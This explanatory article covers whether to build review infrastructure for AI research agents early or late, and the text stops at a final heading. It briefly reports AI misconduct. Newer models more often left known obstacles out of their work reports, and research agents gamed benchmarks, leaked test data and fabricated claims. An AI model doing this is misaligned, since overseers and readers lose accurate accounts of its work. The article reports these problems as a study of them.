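# Review and evaluation infrastructure for AI research, and when to build it

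## What the infrastructure is and what the dispute is about

Evaluation infrastructure is the set of shared tools, records, venues and rules that a research community uses to check and rank claims. It includes journals, conferences, public test sets, data archives and policies on who may submit what. Nearly all of it was developed for human researchers. AI research agents, which are AI systems that carry out research steps such as forming hypotheses, running experiments or writing papers with little human help, can now produce claims faster than people can check them. Researchers disagree about whether to build new means of checking now, before the agents become more capable, or later, when it is clearer what needs checking. The dispute covers research about AI, including AI safety, and research that AI agents do in other sciences.

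### How researchers ordinarily check a claim

In physics and computer science, a claim usually appears first as a preprint, a manuscript that its authors post on a public server such as arXiv. Moderators reject clearly unsuitable manuscripts but don't judge whether the claims are true. The authors then submit the manuscript to a journal or conference for peer review, in which an editor sends it to a few other researchers, who read it, score it and list its weaknesses. Reviewers mostly judge the text. They seldom rerun the code and almost never repeat an experiment, so a well-written paper with a wrong result can be accepted.

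Replication, in which another team repeats the work to see whether the result holds, is a more decisive test. It is also rarer, because it can cost as much as the original study and earns little credit. Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that journals have long selected for significant findings as well as sound ones. As a result, replications and negative results have been hard to publish. Correction comes last, when someone finds an error after publication. The journal can attach a notice or retract the paper, but later papers that relied on it usually stay as they were.

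According to Törnberg, this arrangement depends on some facts about people. Writing a paper took time and effort, which limited how many there were to review. Researchers had professional identities and reputations to protect, and reviewers' expertise was at least partly independent of the author's and of each other's. An agent, by contrast, can write papers quickly, its operator can copy or replace it at will, and two agents with different names may run on the same underlying model and make the same mistakes. Submissions are rising and the old limits on them are weaker, though human review has not collapsed.

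### Four kinds of infrastructure

A *consensus mechanism* is a procedure that combines several reviewers' judgments into one verdict. For example, an area chair at a conference reads three or four reviews that may contradict each other and decides whether to accept the paper. A vote or an average of scores would also count.

In *adversarial review*, someone is assigned to find problems with a claim or rewarded for finding them. Software companies run a version of this when they pay strangers for each security flaw they report. By contrast, an ordinary peer reviewer is asked for a balanced opinion and gains nothing from a long search for a fatal error.

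A *shared benchmark* is a common set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare systems or methods. In crash tests, for example, every car model hits the same barrier at the same speed, so buyers can compare the ratings.

*Governance tools* are enforceable rules on submission, disclosure, identity and sanctions, together with the means to apply them. This definition excludes guidelines that nobody can enforce. Some conferences, for example, require authors to review other people's papers and can reject the submissions of those who don't. Another example is arXiv's cap on submissions.

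Real projects tend to mix these. *OmniScientist* (2025), a proposal for a shared research environment for humans and agents, criticizes builders of "AI scientists" for treating discovery as a standalone search problem and leaving out the peer review, attribution and collaboration that human science relies on. On its evaluation platform, ScienceArena, human experts compare two anonymous research outputs side by side and vote for the better one. The platform converts the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where beating a highly rated opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. The resulting ranking serves as a benchmark, but it is produced by a consensus mechanism, so its quality depends on the voters' judgment. The proposal also includes a record of which agent or person contributed each idea, dataset and result. Disclosure rules would need something like this record,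 though it is not itself a rule.

### What AI research agents can do at the end of 2026

The best-documented case is The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic collaborators. A user names a subfield of machine learning. The system proposes research ideas and discards those too close to papers it finds in a literature database. It then writes code and runs experiments, trying many variants and continuing from the best. It writes up the results as a conference-style paper, and an Automated Reviewer, also built on a language model, grades the paper.

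In 2025 the team sent three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell below it. The organisers said they would most likely have accepted the higher-scoring paper if the team had not withdrawn it as planned.

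Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, acknowledge the limits of this result. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, against 32 percent at the main conference. People selected the most promising outputs at each stage, although they did not edit the papers. The team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference, and it lists naive ideas, wrong implementations and inaccurate citations among the common failures. *Nature* published the work on 26 March 2026, with the authors in a different order, as Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. Sakana AI says the path to that publication took a year and a half. The *Nature* paper is the human team's account of its system, and is separate from the paper the system wrote, which passed review at a workshop.

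The Automated Reviewer is itself a small consensus mechanism. It produces five reviews, and then the model acts as area chair and makes a decision based on all five. The team tested it on ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent to have been in the model's training data, and its balanced accuracy was 0.66. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Human reviewers also scored 0.66 in a 2021 study of consistency at NeurIPS, another leading conference, and Yamada and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer is comparable to human reviewers.

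The human reviewers and the Automated Reviewer are equally accurate on average, but their error rates are reversed. Judged against the reference decisions, the human reviewers accepted 17 percent of the papers they should have rejected and rejected 52 percent of those they should have accepted. For the Automated Reviewer, the figures are 52 percent and 17 percent. Acceptance by the Automated Reviewer is therefore weaker evidence of a paper's quality. It multiplies the odds that a paper should be accepted by about 1.6 (0.83 divided by 0.52), compared with about 2.8 (0.48 divided by 0.17) for acceptance by the human reviewers.

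More recent figures come from OpenAI and are all self-reported. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

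OpenAI's 18 November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring a training run to 35 percent for launching one and 25 percent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

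It is uncertain how much of the rise reflects better agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) includes OpenAI's own caveat that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The volume of agent work is less ambiguous. Each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, eleven times the May level. Infobae also reports that the researchers behind the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, credited every core idea to people. Some of them described working out ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

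For anyone checking AI research, complaints about the agents' work matter as much as their success rates. OpenAI researchers told the company that agents produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the November models, describes a related problem. The new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, a finding quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The card also gives OpenAI's own assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

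AI agents have done worse in outside tests, partly because those tests set harder problems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a six-day study in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, received the same starting points as two human teams preparing conference submissions, with a computing budget but no scientific help. The agent completed a good deal of engineering, but neither of its two papers made substantive progress on the problem, and experts rejected both. In another study, only ten of thirty-seven manuscripts from autonomous systems passed automated review, and human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work. These results do not contradict OpenAI's, since a task of a few hours with a clear goal differs from a week on an open question, and OpenAI's October figures cover later models.

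*ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that two automated reviewers scored its system's papers higher on average than accepted papers from ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. The system took those accepted papers as inputs, so it had strong work to build on each time. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports more modest results for an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop, below the standard of a main conference, and low on novelty. Nobody calibrated those ratings against human decisions.

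Mathematics may be a separate case, because a computer can do much of the checking. thezvi mentions a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, obtained with Anthropic's Claude and written in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, such a proof needs far less human review than an experiment does. Most research has no equivalent of Lean, so estimates of how good the agents are rely on peer reviewers, automated reviewers and company classifiers, whose adequacy is in dispute.

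### What "building early" can mean

Suppose someone proposes that every paper written by an agent must name the underlying model and the person or organisation that runs the agent. "Building" this rule early could mean several things, some of which take much more work than others.

*Designing* it means drafting the wording, deciding what counts as a paper written by an agent, and perhaps writing the software that would record the information. This takes some people's time but binds nobody, and the designers can discard a bad draft.

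*Piloting* a rule means that one venue applies it for a limited time, to people who chose to take part, and records what happens. Agents4Science, a 2025 venue for AI-generated research, and the ICLR workshop experiment were both pilots in this sense.

*Making it compulsory* means that the main journals, conferences and preprint servers refuse papers that don't comply. Authors and software makers then adapt to the rule, which makes it hard to remove. In the extreme case, called lock-in, a rule or standard is too hard to replace even though a better one is known.

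Many apparent disagreements come from mixing these up. One person says the field must create standards now, meaning that someone should draft a few and try them. Another replies that it is too early for standards, meaning too early to impose any. Both could support the same plan. Yamada and colleagues in effect held both views. They ran a live trial of machine-written papers in peer review, and they withdrew the successful paper because they did not want to set a precedent before the community had clear standards for disclosure and evaluation.

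Disagreement remains about when to move from one stage to the next, most of all for rules that a small pilot cannot test properly. For example, a requirement to identify an agent's operator does little at a single venue if operators can take their papers elsewhere.

Supporters of building the infrastructure first want the means of checking research to work, and the essential rules to be mandatory, before agents become much more capable. They expect institutions to change more slowly than agents do.

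Some want to delay new shared tools and binding rules until more capable agents exist and people can study them. They doubt that anyone can yet say which failures the infrastructure will have to catch.

Those who would build provisionally want to start using rules now and treat each one as a hypothesis that evidence can overturn. Törnberg proposes to test rules by running matched populations of AI agents under different ones and comparing the results.

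## The case for building first

A researcher who gets a better AI system can write more papers the same week, but expanding a community's capacity to check those papers takes much longer. Someone has to train reviewers, write software that reruns experiments, and persuade journals to ask for records the software can use. If both efforts begin on the same day, the community could spend years producing claims faster than it can check them. Supporters of building first therefore want to start expanding the capacity to check papers before the shortage is obvious.

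Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the effort of writing a paper limited the number of papers and filtered out many unreliable ones. AI has reduced that effort much more than it has reduced the effort of checking. An author works out an argument once, but every reader who wants to rely on it has to reconstruct it from the prose, including its unstated assumptions. Reviewers can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty or importance from its abstract and a figure, but they have to reconstruct the argument to judge whether the evidence supports the claims. Ma therefore considers this reconstruction the bottleneck.

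Supporters of building first have little confidence that institutions will catch up quickly, because peer review has changed slowly in the past. Mo (2026) points out in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that *Nature* made outside refereeing compulsory only in 1973, and that earlier changes in how scientists check each other's work took decades. Those changes also relied on authors whom colleagues could question, and there may be no such person when an agent has worked alone for a week.

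### A model of verification pressure

The most explicit version of the argument is a mathematical model from January 2026 by You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*. It begins with three quantities. R is the number of claims that arrive in a given period, C is the cost of checking one claim decisively, and B is the amount of checking the community can do in that period. Verification pressure is then

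Λ = R·C/B.

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, a decisive check takes 20 hours per paper, and the reviewers have 10,000 hours between them. Checking every paper would take 20,000 hours, twice what the reviewers have, so Λ is 2. The cost C, as defined by You and colleagues, is the raw cost divided by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how decisive the check is, so a 20-hour check with a decisiveness of one half counts as 40 hours. A mathematical proof may take months to check, but the check usually settles the matter.

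The share of claims that reviewers manage to check is

q = min(1, 1/Λ).

At Λ = 2 they check half of the papers, and at Λ = 4 a quarter. Each checked paper gets a score equal to its true scientific value, T. Any other paper gets T plus an error, Δ, which averages zero across papers and is unrelated to T. The error stands for everything that can mislead a reviewer who only reads the text, such as polished writing or a benchmark score from a lucky run. The ratio r is the variance of these errors divided by the variance of true value, so r = 1 means that the errors vary as much as true value does.

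You and colleagues want to know how closely scores follow true value. They measure this by the correlation between the two, which they call truth-coupling, and derive

ρ = (1 + (1−q)²·r)^(−1/2).

With r = 1, this gives a ρ of about 0.89 at Λ = 2 and 0.80 at Λ = 4.

However, the formula doesn't match the situation it is supposed to describe. The proof in Appendix C starts from the score T + (1−q)Δ and is correct for that score. But this expression averages the checked and unchecked scores, as though every paper received a partial check that removed the same fraction of its error. In the situation that You and colleagues describe in words, reviewers either check a paper or don't. Some papers then have no error and the rest have all of it, and the variance of the error is (1−q)·r relative to that of true value, without the square. Truth-coupling is lower as a result:

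| Λ | Share checked (q) | ρ, published formula | ρ, each paper either checked or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

(All rows use r = 1.)

The correction strengthens the case for building first. To keep ρ at 0.9 with r = 1, reviewers must check 77 percent of papers under the corrected formula, compared with 52 percent under the published one. The table also shows that ρ falls more when Λ rises from 1 to 2 than when it rises from 2 to 10, because with r = 1 even unchecked scores have a correlation of 0.71 with true value.

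The ratio r may itself rise. In another appendix, You and colleagues consider a researcher who tries many variants of a method and reports only the best. If gains follow a Pareto distribution, where most are small and a few are very large, the typical best result grows with the number of attempts, even when none of the gain would survive a rerun. With a tail exponent of 3, going from 10 attempts to 1,000 multiplies the typical reported gain by about 4.6. They offer this as an illustration and don't claim that every field works this way, but agents make extra attempts easier.

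The last part of the model is about authors. Each researcher has one unit of effort to divide between making claims true, e, and making them look good to someone who won't check, 1 − e. The payoff is

f(e) + (1−q)·γ·(1−e),

where f is the return on honest work, which rises with e but by less and less, and γ is how well appearances pay when nobody checks. The researcher moves effort from one to the other until a little more of either would pay the same. If appearances pay at least as well as even the first bit of honest work, so that (1−q)·γ ≥ f′(0), the best choice is to spend no effort on truth at all.

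For example, let f(e) = 2e − e², so that f′(0) = 2, and suppose reviewers check half of the papers. With γ = 1, the researcher puts three quarters of their effort into honest work. If better writing tools raise γ to 4, the researcher does best by putting no effort into honest work.

### What the predicted collapse depends on

You et al. call this collapse "a mathematical inevitability" if capacity B stays fixed while the number of claims and the ease of imitation grow exponentially. That condition is demanding, because a shortage of checking is not enough unless faking also becomes more rewarding. The term 1−q can never exceed 1, so in the example with γ = 1, the researcher would still put half of their effort into honest work even if nobody checked anything.

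The assumption that B is fixed matters more to the dispute, because people who prefer to wait deny it. They expect AI to check papers as well as write them, and some conferences have already tried AI reviewers. You and colleagues partly agree. They propose using AI to increase B, and they list the fixed capacity among the model's limitations. The model therefore supports the claim that scores and then incentives will deteriorate if capacity doesn't keep up, but not the claim that capacity will fall behind. You and colleagues give no measured value of Λ or r for any venue, though they explain how someone could estimate them, for instance by timing reviewers or by rerunning a sample of published experiments and comparing the gains. They also say that a venue where scores continued to follow true value closely despite high Λ and high r would count against the model.

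Review capacity could even shrink. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models an editor who can see how ambitious a researcher's project is, but not how good it is. Ambition used to help the editor identify strong researchers, because weak ones found ambitious work hard to imitate. As research gets easier to produce, the editor has to demand ever broader projects to tell the two groups apart, and broad projects take longer to review. Eventually the editor stops trying to separate some of the researchers, so reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers. They then volunteer less, because Achim assumes that their willingness to review depends on how much their reviewing contributes to science.

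In Achim's model, once production technology passes a certain level, reviewer capacity and verified knowledge stop rising and may fall, even if the editor responds as well as possible. This happens because the editor can't see quality. If quality were visible, easier production would never reduce either of them and could increase both. Achim finds that better checking technology and more informative first screening both help, partly because they make reviewing worth people's time again. That is a good reason to build them, but the model doesn't cover timing, so it can't show that anyone must build them early.

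Reviewers have become harder to recruit. Achim cites data from a large submission system showing that the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over the same period, so the number of acceptances did not fall and probably rose a little. The decline began long before language models. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56 percent in 2003 to 37 percent in 2015. These figures fit a roughly level supply of reviewing up to 2024 better than a shrinking one.

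### How fast submissions are growing

The best-known figures come from arXiv. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, then about two years to double again. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Most of the increase since 2024 probably came in 2026, because Achim puts the growth in arXiv's yearly total between 2024 and 2025 at only 14.3 percent.

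Growth has been fastest in AI. The Insider (2026) reports that submissions to cs.AI, arXiv's artificial intelligence category, rose more than sixfold in two years. Gault (2026), writing for 404 Media, attributes a sixfold rise to computer science as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with arXiv's total submissions only doubling. Gault also quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. If so, arXiv could relieve some of the pressure by limiting submissions from those authors, without new ways to check papers.

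Submissions to journals and conferences are also rising. According to Achim, Elsevier's submissions rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and Springer Nature's rose by more than 30 percent to 3.1 million in 2025. For comparison, the number of published papers grew by about 4 to 6 percent a year over much of the twentieth century. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS received 75 percent more submissions in 2025 than in 2023, and says that this increase overwhelmed its reviewers and let AI-generated research into the programme.

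Their own study is the most detailed one of what the extra papers are like. Gartenberg and colleagues are the AI task force of *Organization Science*, a management journal, and had access to its records. They analysed all 6,957 first-round submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, and 10,389 reviews. They ran each abstract through Pangram, a commercial tool that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), having confirmed on a smaller sample that abstracts were representative of whole manuscripts. Detectors misjudge some individual texts, so the team reported only overall trends. Their baseline was the two years before ChatGPT's release, when the detector should find almost no AI writing.

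Submissions were 42 percent higher in January 2024 to November 2025 than in January 2022 to November 2023. The team labels the earlier period "before ChatGPT", but ChatGPT came out about halfway through that period, in November 2022. If AI had already increased submissions in 2023, a cleaner comparison would show a larger rise. The prose also became harder to read. Flesch Reading Ease, a score based on the length of words and sentences, was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. Readability is a poor guide to the quality of the research, since sound studies are often hard to read.

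The editors' decisions are more informative. Carrigan's *Using LLMs to help you write papers doesn’t help you get them published* quotes the study's finding that manuscripts with AI scores above 30 percent had a desk-rejection rate (the share editors reject without sending to reviewers) nearly 30 percentage points higher than the others. Only 3.2 percent of papers with scores of 70 percent or more received an invitation to revise and resubmit, while over three times that share of papers with little AI text did.

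These numbers complicate the argument for building first. In the model, reviewers check papers at random, and polish improves a paper's chances when they don't check. At this journal, editors screened out most of the heavily AI-written papers at the first stage, and the writing seems to have hurt their chances. An early rejection also takes far less work than a full check, so a 42 percent rise in submissions need not raise verification pressure by as much. But Pangram can't detect AI use in the analysis or the code, so the study can't show whether editors also catch weak research that a person wrote up well. The screening is also done by volunteers, and Gartenberg and colleagues write that "the humans are getting tired".

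Some reviews are also becoming less useful. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III*, the editors' own summary, says that over 30 percent of reviews show some AI involvement, and that these reviews focus on theory at the expense of data and methods. The editors mostly rely on reviews by people instead, so a count of completed reviews would overstate the journal's reviewing capacity.

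There is less evidence on whether decisions have become worse. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports an estimate, based on 18,787 submissions, that the link between acceptance and later citation has weakened. The model predicts this kind of decline, but citations also depend on visibility and fashion, so the weaker link is only an indirect sign that truth-coupling has fallen.

### How much of the growth is due to AI

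Gartenberg and colleagues attribute "nearly all" of the 42 percent rise in submissions at their journal to AI-generated writing. Papers with little or no AI text became fewer, while papers with more of it increased by enough to cover both that decline and the overall rise. But many people who now write with AI would have submitted a paper anyway, which is presumably why the human-written group shrank. The figures don't distinguish those papers from the ones that exist only because of AI. The team also found that AI writing increased most at business schools that had earlier changed their publishing habits in response to an influential list of approved journals. This suggests that pressure to publish encourages AI use, but it doesn't show how many additional papers there were.

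Editors elsewhere are unsure of AI's role. On a panel described in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), one editor thought AI had probably contributed to the substantial growth at his association's journals. Another had seen more incoherent papers but couldn't tell whether AI was the cause.

Between 2016 and 2024, arXiv's September submissions grew by about 9.6 percent a year. At that rate, arXiv would have received roughly 24,700 in September 2026. It received 40,363, some 15,600 more. That excess is about four fifths of the increase since September 2024, and AI is the obvious explanation for most of it.

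Studies of individual authors explain only part of the excess. *AI-Augmented Peer Review and Scientific Productivity* (2026) found that adopting language models was associated with 36.2 percent more output on arXiv, 52.9 percent more on the biology server bioRxiv and 59.8 percent more on SSRN, which mainly serves the social sciences. Even if every arXiv author had started without AI and then gained 36.2 percent, September's total would have been about 33,700. However, the study's data ended in June 2024, and later tools are much stronger, so the effect may now be larger. New authors may also account for some of the excess. On the other hand, the study may overstate AI's effect, because early adopters may have been about to publish more anyway.

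*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) addresses that last problem by matching researchers in the social and behavioural sciences whose writing showed signs of AI use with similar researchers whose writing did not. The AI users published much more, and the gap grew over time, but the journals they published in were only modestly better. Matching can't rule out every hidden difference between the groups, but the result makes it less likely that the AI users were simply more productive to begin with.

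AI is therefore probably behind most of the recent acceleration at arXiv, though nobody has measured its share. If the growth comes from authors adopting AI as a writing aid, submissions should level off once nearly everyone has it, but if AI systems are doing more and more of the research, growth could continue for as long as the systems improve.

### Why supporters don't want to wait for clear signs

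Mo makes the most dramatic forecast. The evaluation organisation METR has found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Mo calculates that if this continues for five years and human capacity to check stays constant, the gap between output and verification could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000. But task length doesn't measure how many claims need checking. The same calculation for the two years to September 2026 gives a factor of 11 to 64, while arXiv submissions only doubled. Public submissions miss some of the work, such as the agent research inside OpenAI, but Mo's figures are still much too high as a forecast of how many papers people will have to check.

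The case for building first depends heavily on how long construction takes. Suppose that the load doubles every two years, as arXiv's has, and that new checking capacity takes four years to build. A community that starts when Λ reaches 1 will be at Λ = 4 by the time it finishes, with a truth-coupling ρ of 0.76 if r = 1. It will also need four times the capacity it had at the start. If building takes six months, Λ only reaches about 1.2 and ρ stays at about 0.93, so waiting does little harm. A rule can take effect quickly. arXiv announced a monthly cap and applied it the same day, but Boboris calls the cap a stopgap, meant partly to give arXiv time to improve its moderation tools.

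Waiting for visible failure is risky, according to You and colleagues, because the usual signs of health reveal problems too late. The point at which honest effort stops being worthwhile doesn't depend on the size of a venue's errors, r. If a respected venue had small errors, say r = 0.1, and its reviewers checked only a quarter of the papers, its scores would still have a correlation of about 0.96 with true value, even if appearances were rewarded so well that authors no longer had a reason to try to be right. Correlation shows whether better papers get better scores, and it can stay high while all the papers get worse. A venue's reputation can also stay high, since it reflects years when there was less to check.

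Delay can also mean losing evidence. Mo cites Luo and colleagues, who evaluated two open-source systems that automate research. They found that the systems chose favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused metrics and selected results after the fact. These faults are easy to miss in the finished papers, and Luo and colleagues needed the logs and code to detect them. When an agent tries 10,000 configurations overnight, nobody can write up afterwards what it did, so Mo wants research software to record prompts, outputs and decisions automatically. A better reviewer in 2030 would need these records to re-examine a paper from 2026. This is a strong reason to start at least the record-keeping now, even if the forecasts of volume are wrong.

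Ma adds that unreliable papers do harm for as long as they remain in the literature, because other authors cite them and AI developers train models on them. Ma therefore wants authors to supply a "blueprint" with each paper, a chart that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions so that people or software can check one link at a time. Making the blueprint is extra work that an author does once, and it saves work for everyone who later checks the paper. Ma has built a prototype but acknowledges that a good blueprint takes expert judgment and will vary by field.

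Supporters therefore have a fairly specific idea of what to build first. You et al. would have AI run tests whose results a person can inspect, such as rerunning an experiment with different random seeds to see whether a half-percent improvement on a benchmark is real. Venues would also audit a random sample of accepted papers, so that publishing a fragile result becomes risky for its authors. They oppose AI reviewers trained to predict human scores, because such tools produce more verdicts without more checking. The Automated Reviewer in The AI Scientist is open to this objection, since its developers judged it by how well it matched conferences' decisions.

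Ma gives two reasons to doubt that stronger AI will solve the problem without special effort. The first is that even if the best systems become reliable, paper mills and careless authors can go on using worse ones, as long as journals and employers reward papers that merely look plausible. This seems right. The second is that one improvement in generation lets a single person produce many more papers, whereas someone has to apply an improvement in checking to each paper separately. This is less convincing, because once someone has written a program that reruns code or looks for leaked test data, running it on every submission may take little effort. Ma's stronger evidence is that current tools miss many of the significant errors in scientific manuscripts, though that could change.

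## The case for waiting

Few authors argue outright for delaying new ways to check research. People who are optimistic about AI reviewing more often call for using it soon. In Boston University's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Future of Peer Review*, for example, pediatrics professor Howard Bauchner says that peer review at biomedical journals has hardly changed in decades and argues for making AI part of it. Several people each make one part of the case for waiting, and most of them also want something built now.

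### Leaving the work to later AI

Suppose several conferences want software that reruns the experiments in every submitted paper. Their engineers could start building it today. But if they wait two years, AI agents might write most of the code, and the engineers could work on something else in the meantime.

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (David Demitri Africa, 2026) comes closest to making this argument. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified tasks in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, within 6 to 12 months. Running an experiment with set parameters is one such task. Africa also expected that turning a vague worry into a precise question, or deciding which questions deserve attention, would still need human judgment for at least 18 months. Africa therefore wants funders to stop paying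 for people whose main job is execution and instead fund people who are good at choosing and framing problems.

The forecast looks optimistic so far, because OpenAI's agents were still completing fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October. Africa also calls for the field to build research infrastructure now, so that people with good judgment can get more out of the agents.

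Africa's distinction between execution and judgment suggests waiting on only some of the jobs involved in checking research. Rerunning code is mostly execution, and later agents may well write the software for it at little cost. Deciding whether a benchmark measures what a paper says it measures takes a kind of judgment that, according to Africa, AI is unlikely to supply soon.

How much a team saves by waiting depends on how fast its tools improve. Suppose a team would need four years to build a checking system with today's tools, and better AI doubles the team's speed every year. If the team starts now and adopts better tools as they arrive, it finishes in about 1.9 years. If it starts two years from now, it finishes about 2.8 years from now but works for only nine months. Waiting saves 60 percent of the labour but delivers the system ten months later. In that time, a load that doubles every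 two years, as arXiv's has, grows by about a third.

This calculation fits software better than institutions. AI may do little to speed up persuading journals to ask for new records, and Mo's history of refereeing suggests that such changes are slow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine AI compressing a century of technological progress into a few years. They argue that people cannot always leave the resulting problems to future AI systems, because some decisions will have to be made before those systems can help.

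Expert time is scarce too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, 2026) needed 45 scientists to assess reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Scientists who grade today's AI reviewers have less time to review papers themselves, and their grades may be out of date once the next models appear.

### How good AI reviewing has become

Waiting makes sense only if AI gets better at checking research. In October and November 2024, the conference ICLR ran a large randomised trial of an AI system that commented on reviews but did not review the papers itself. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who describe the trial in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), built the system to look for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could post private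 suggestions, which the reviewer was free to ignore. The team randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were due to get feedback. Of the 44,831 reviews, 18,946 received it.

Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group, so the feedback led roughly 17 in every 100 reviewers to make a revision they would not otherwise have made. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. But the team had chosen those 100 from reviews where the reviewer had adopted more than 60 percent of the suggestions, so the comparison shows the feedback at its best.

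Clearer reviews are not necessarily more accurate. The system seldom told reviewers they had misunderstood a paper, because its designers required it to be certain and to quote the relevant passage. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 percent of the others, which is not a statistically significant difference. The trial shows that AI can get people to write more specific reviews, but gives little reason to think that the conference made better decisions.

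A year later AAAI, another major AI conference, had an AI system write complete reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review, at under a dollar per paper. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the use of its models. Every paper also had at least two human reviewers. Each AI review was labeled as such and gave no score or recommendation.

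The system checked each paper in five stages for flaws in its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test a calculation and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, searched the draft for unsupported claims, and revised it.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest difference, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors. On the other three, they judged the AI reviews more likely to exaggerate minor issues, make technical errors and give wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

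The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from AI, so their general views of AI may have affected the ratings. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps because a review without a score is easier to like. The committee members' other answers are more informative. 47 percent agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, but 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews were bad at judging a paper's novelty and importance.

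Biswas and colleagues measured how many errors the system finds by having a language model plant 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference. Another model judged whether each review had caught the flaw. The full system caught 64 percent, while a single prompt asking for a review caught 43 percent. Both did worst on flaws concerning significance, at 45 and 26 percent. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and no human reviewers took the same test.

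Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) mentions an AI reviewer from Stanford whose scores agree with a human's about as well as two humans' scores agree with each other. That is a low standard, since reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* says human reviewers catch fewer errors than people commonly assume. Kim and 57 co-authors list 16 recurring weaknesses that AI reviewers have and human reviewers don't, such as limited knowledge of subfields and difficulty tracking material across several files. They conclude that current AI reviewers can complement human reviewers but not replace them. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, James Zou, who worked on the ICLR trial, describes the field as early and unsettled.

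In about a year, AI systems went from commenting on reviews to writing them. But the two conference trials can't show how fast AI reviewing is improving, because neither conference tested older and newer models on the same task.

### Tools that better models make unnecessary

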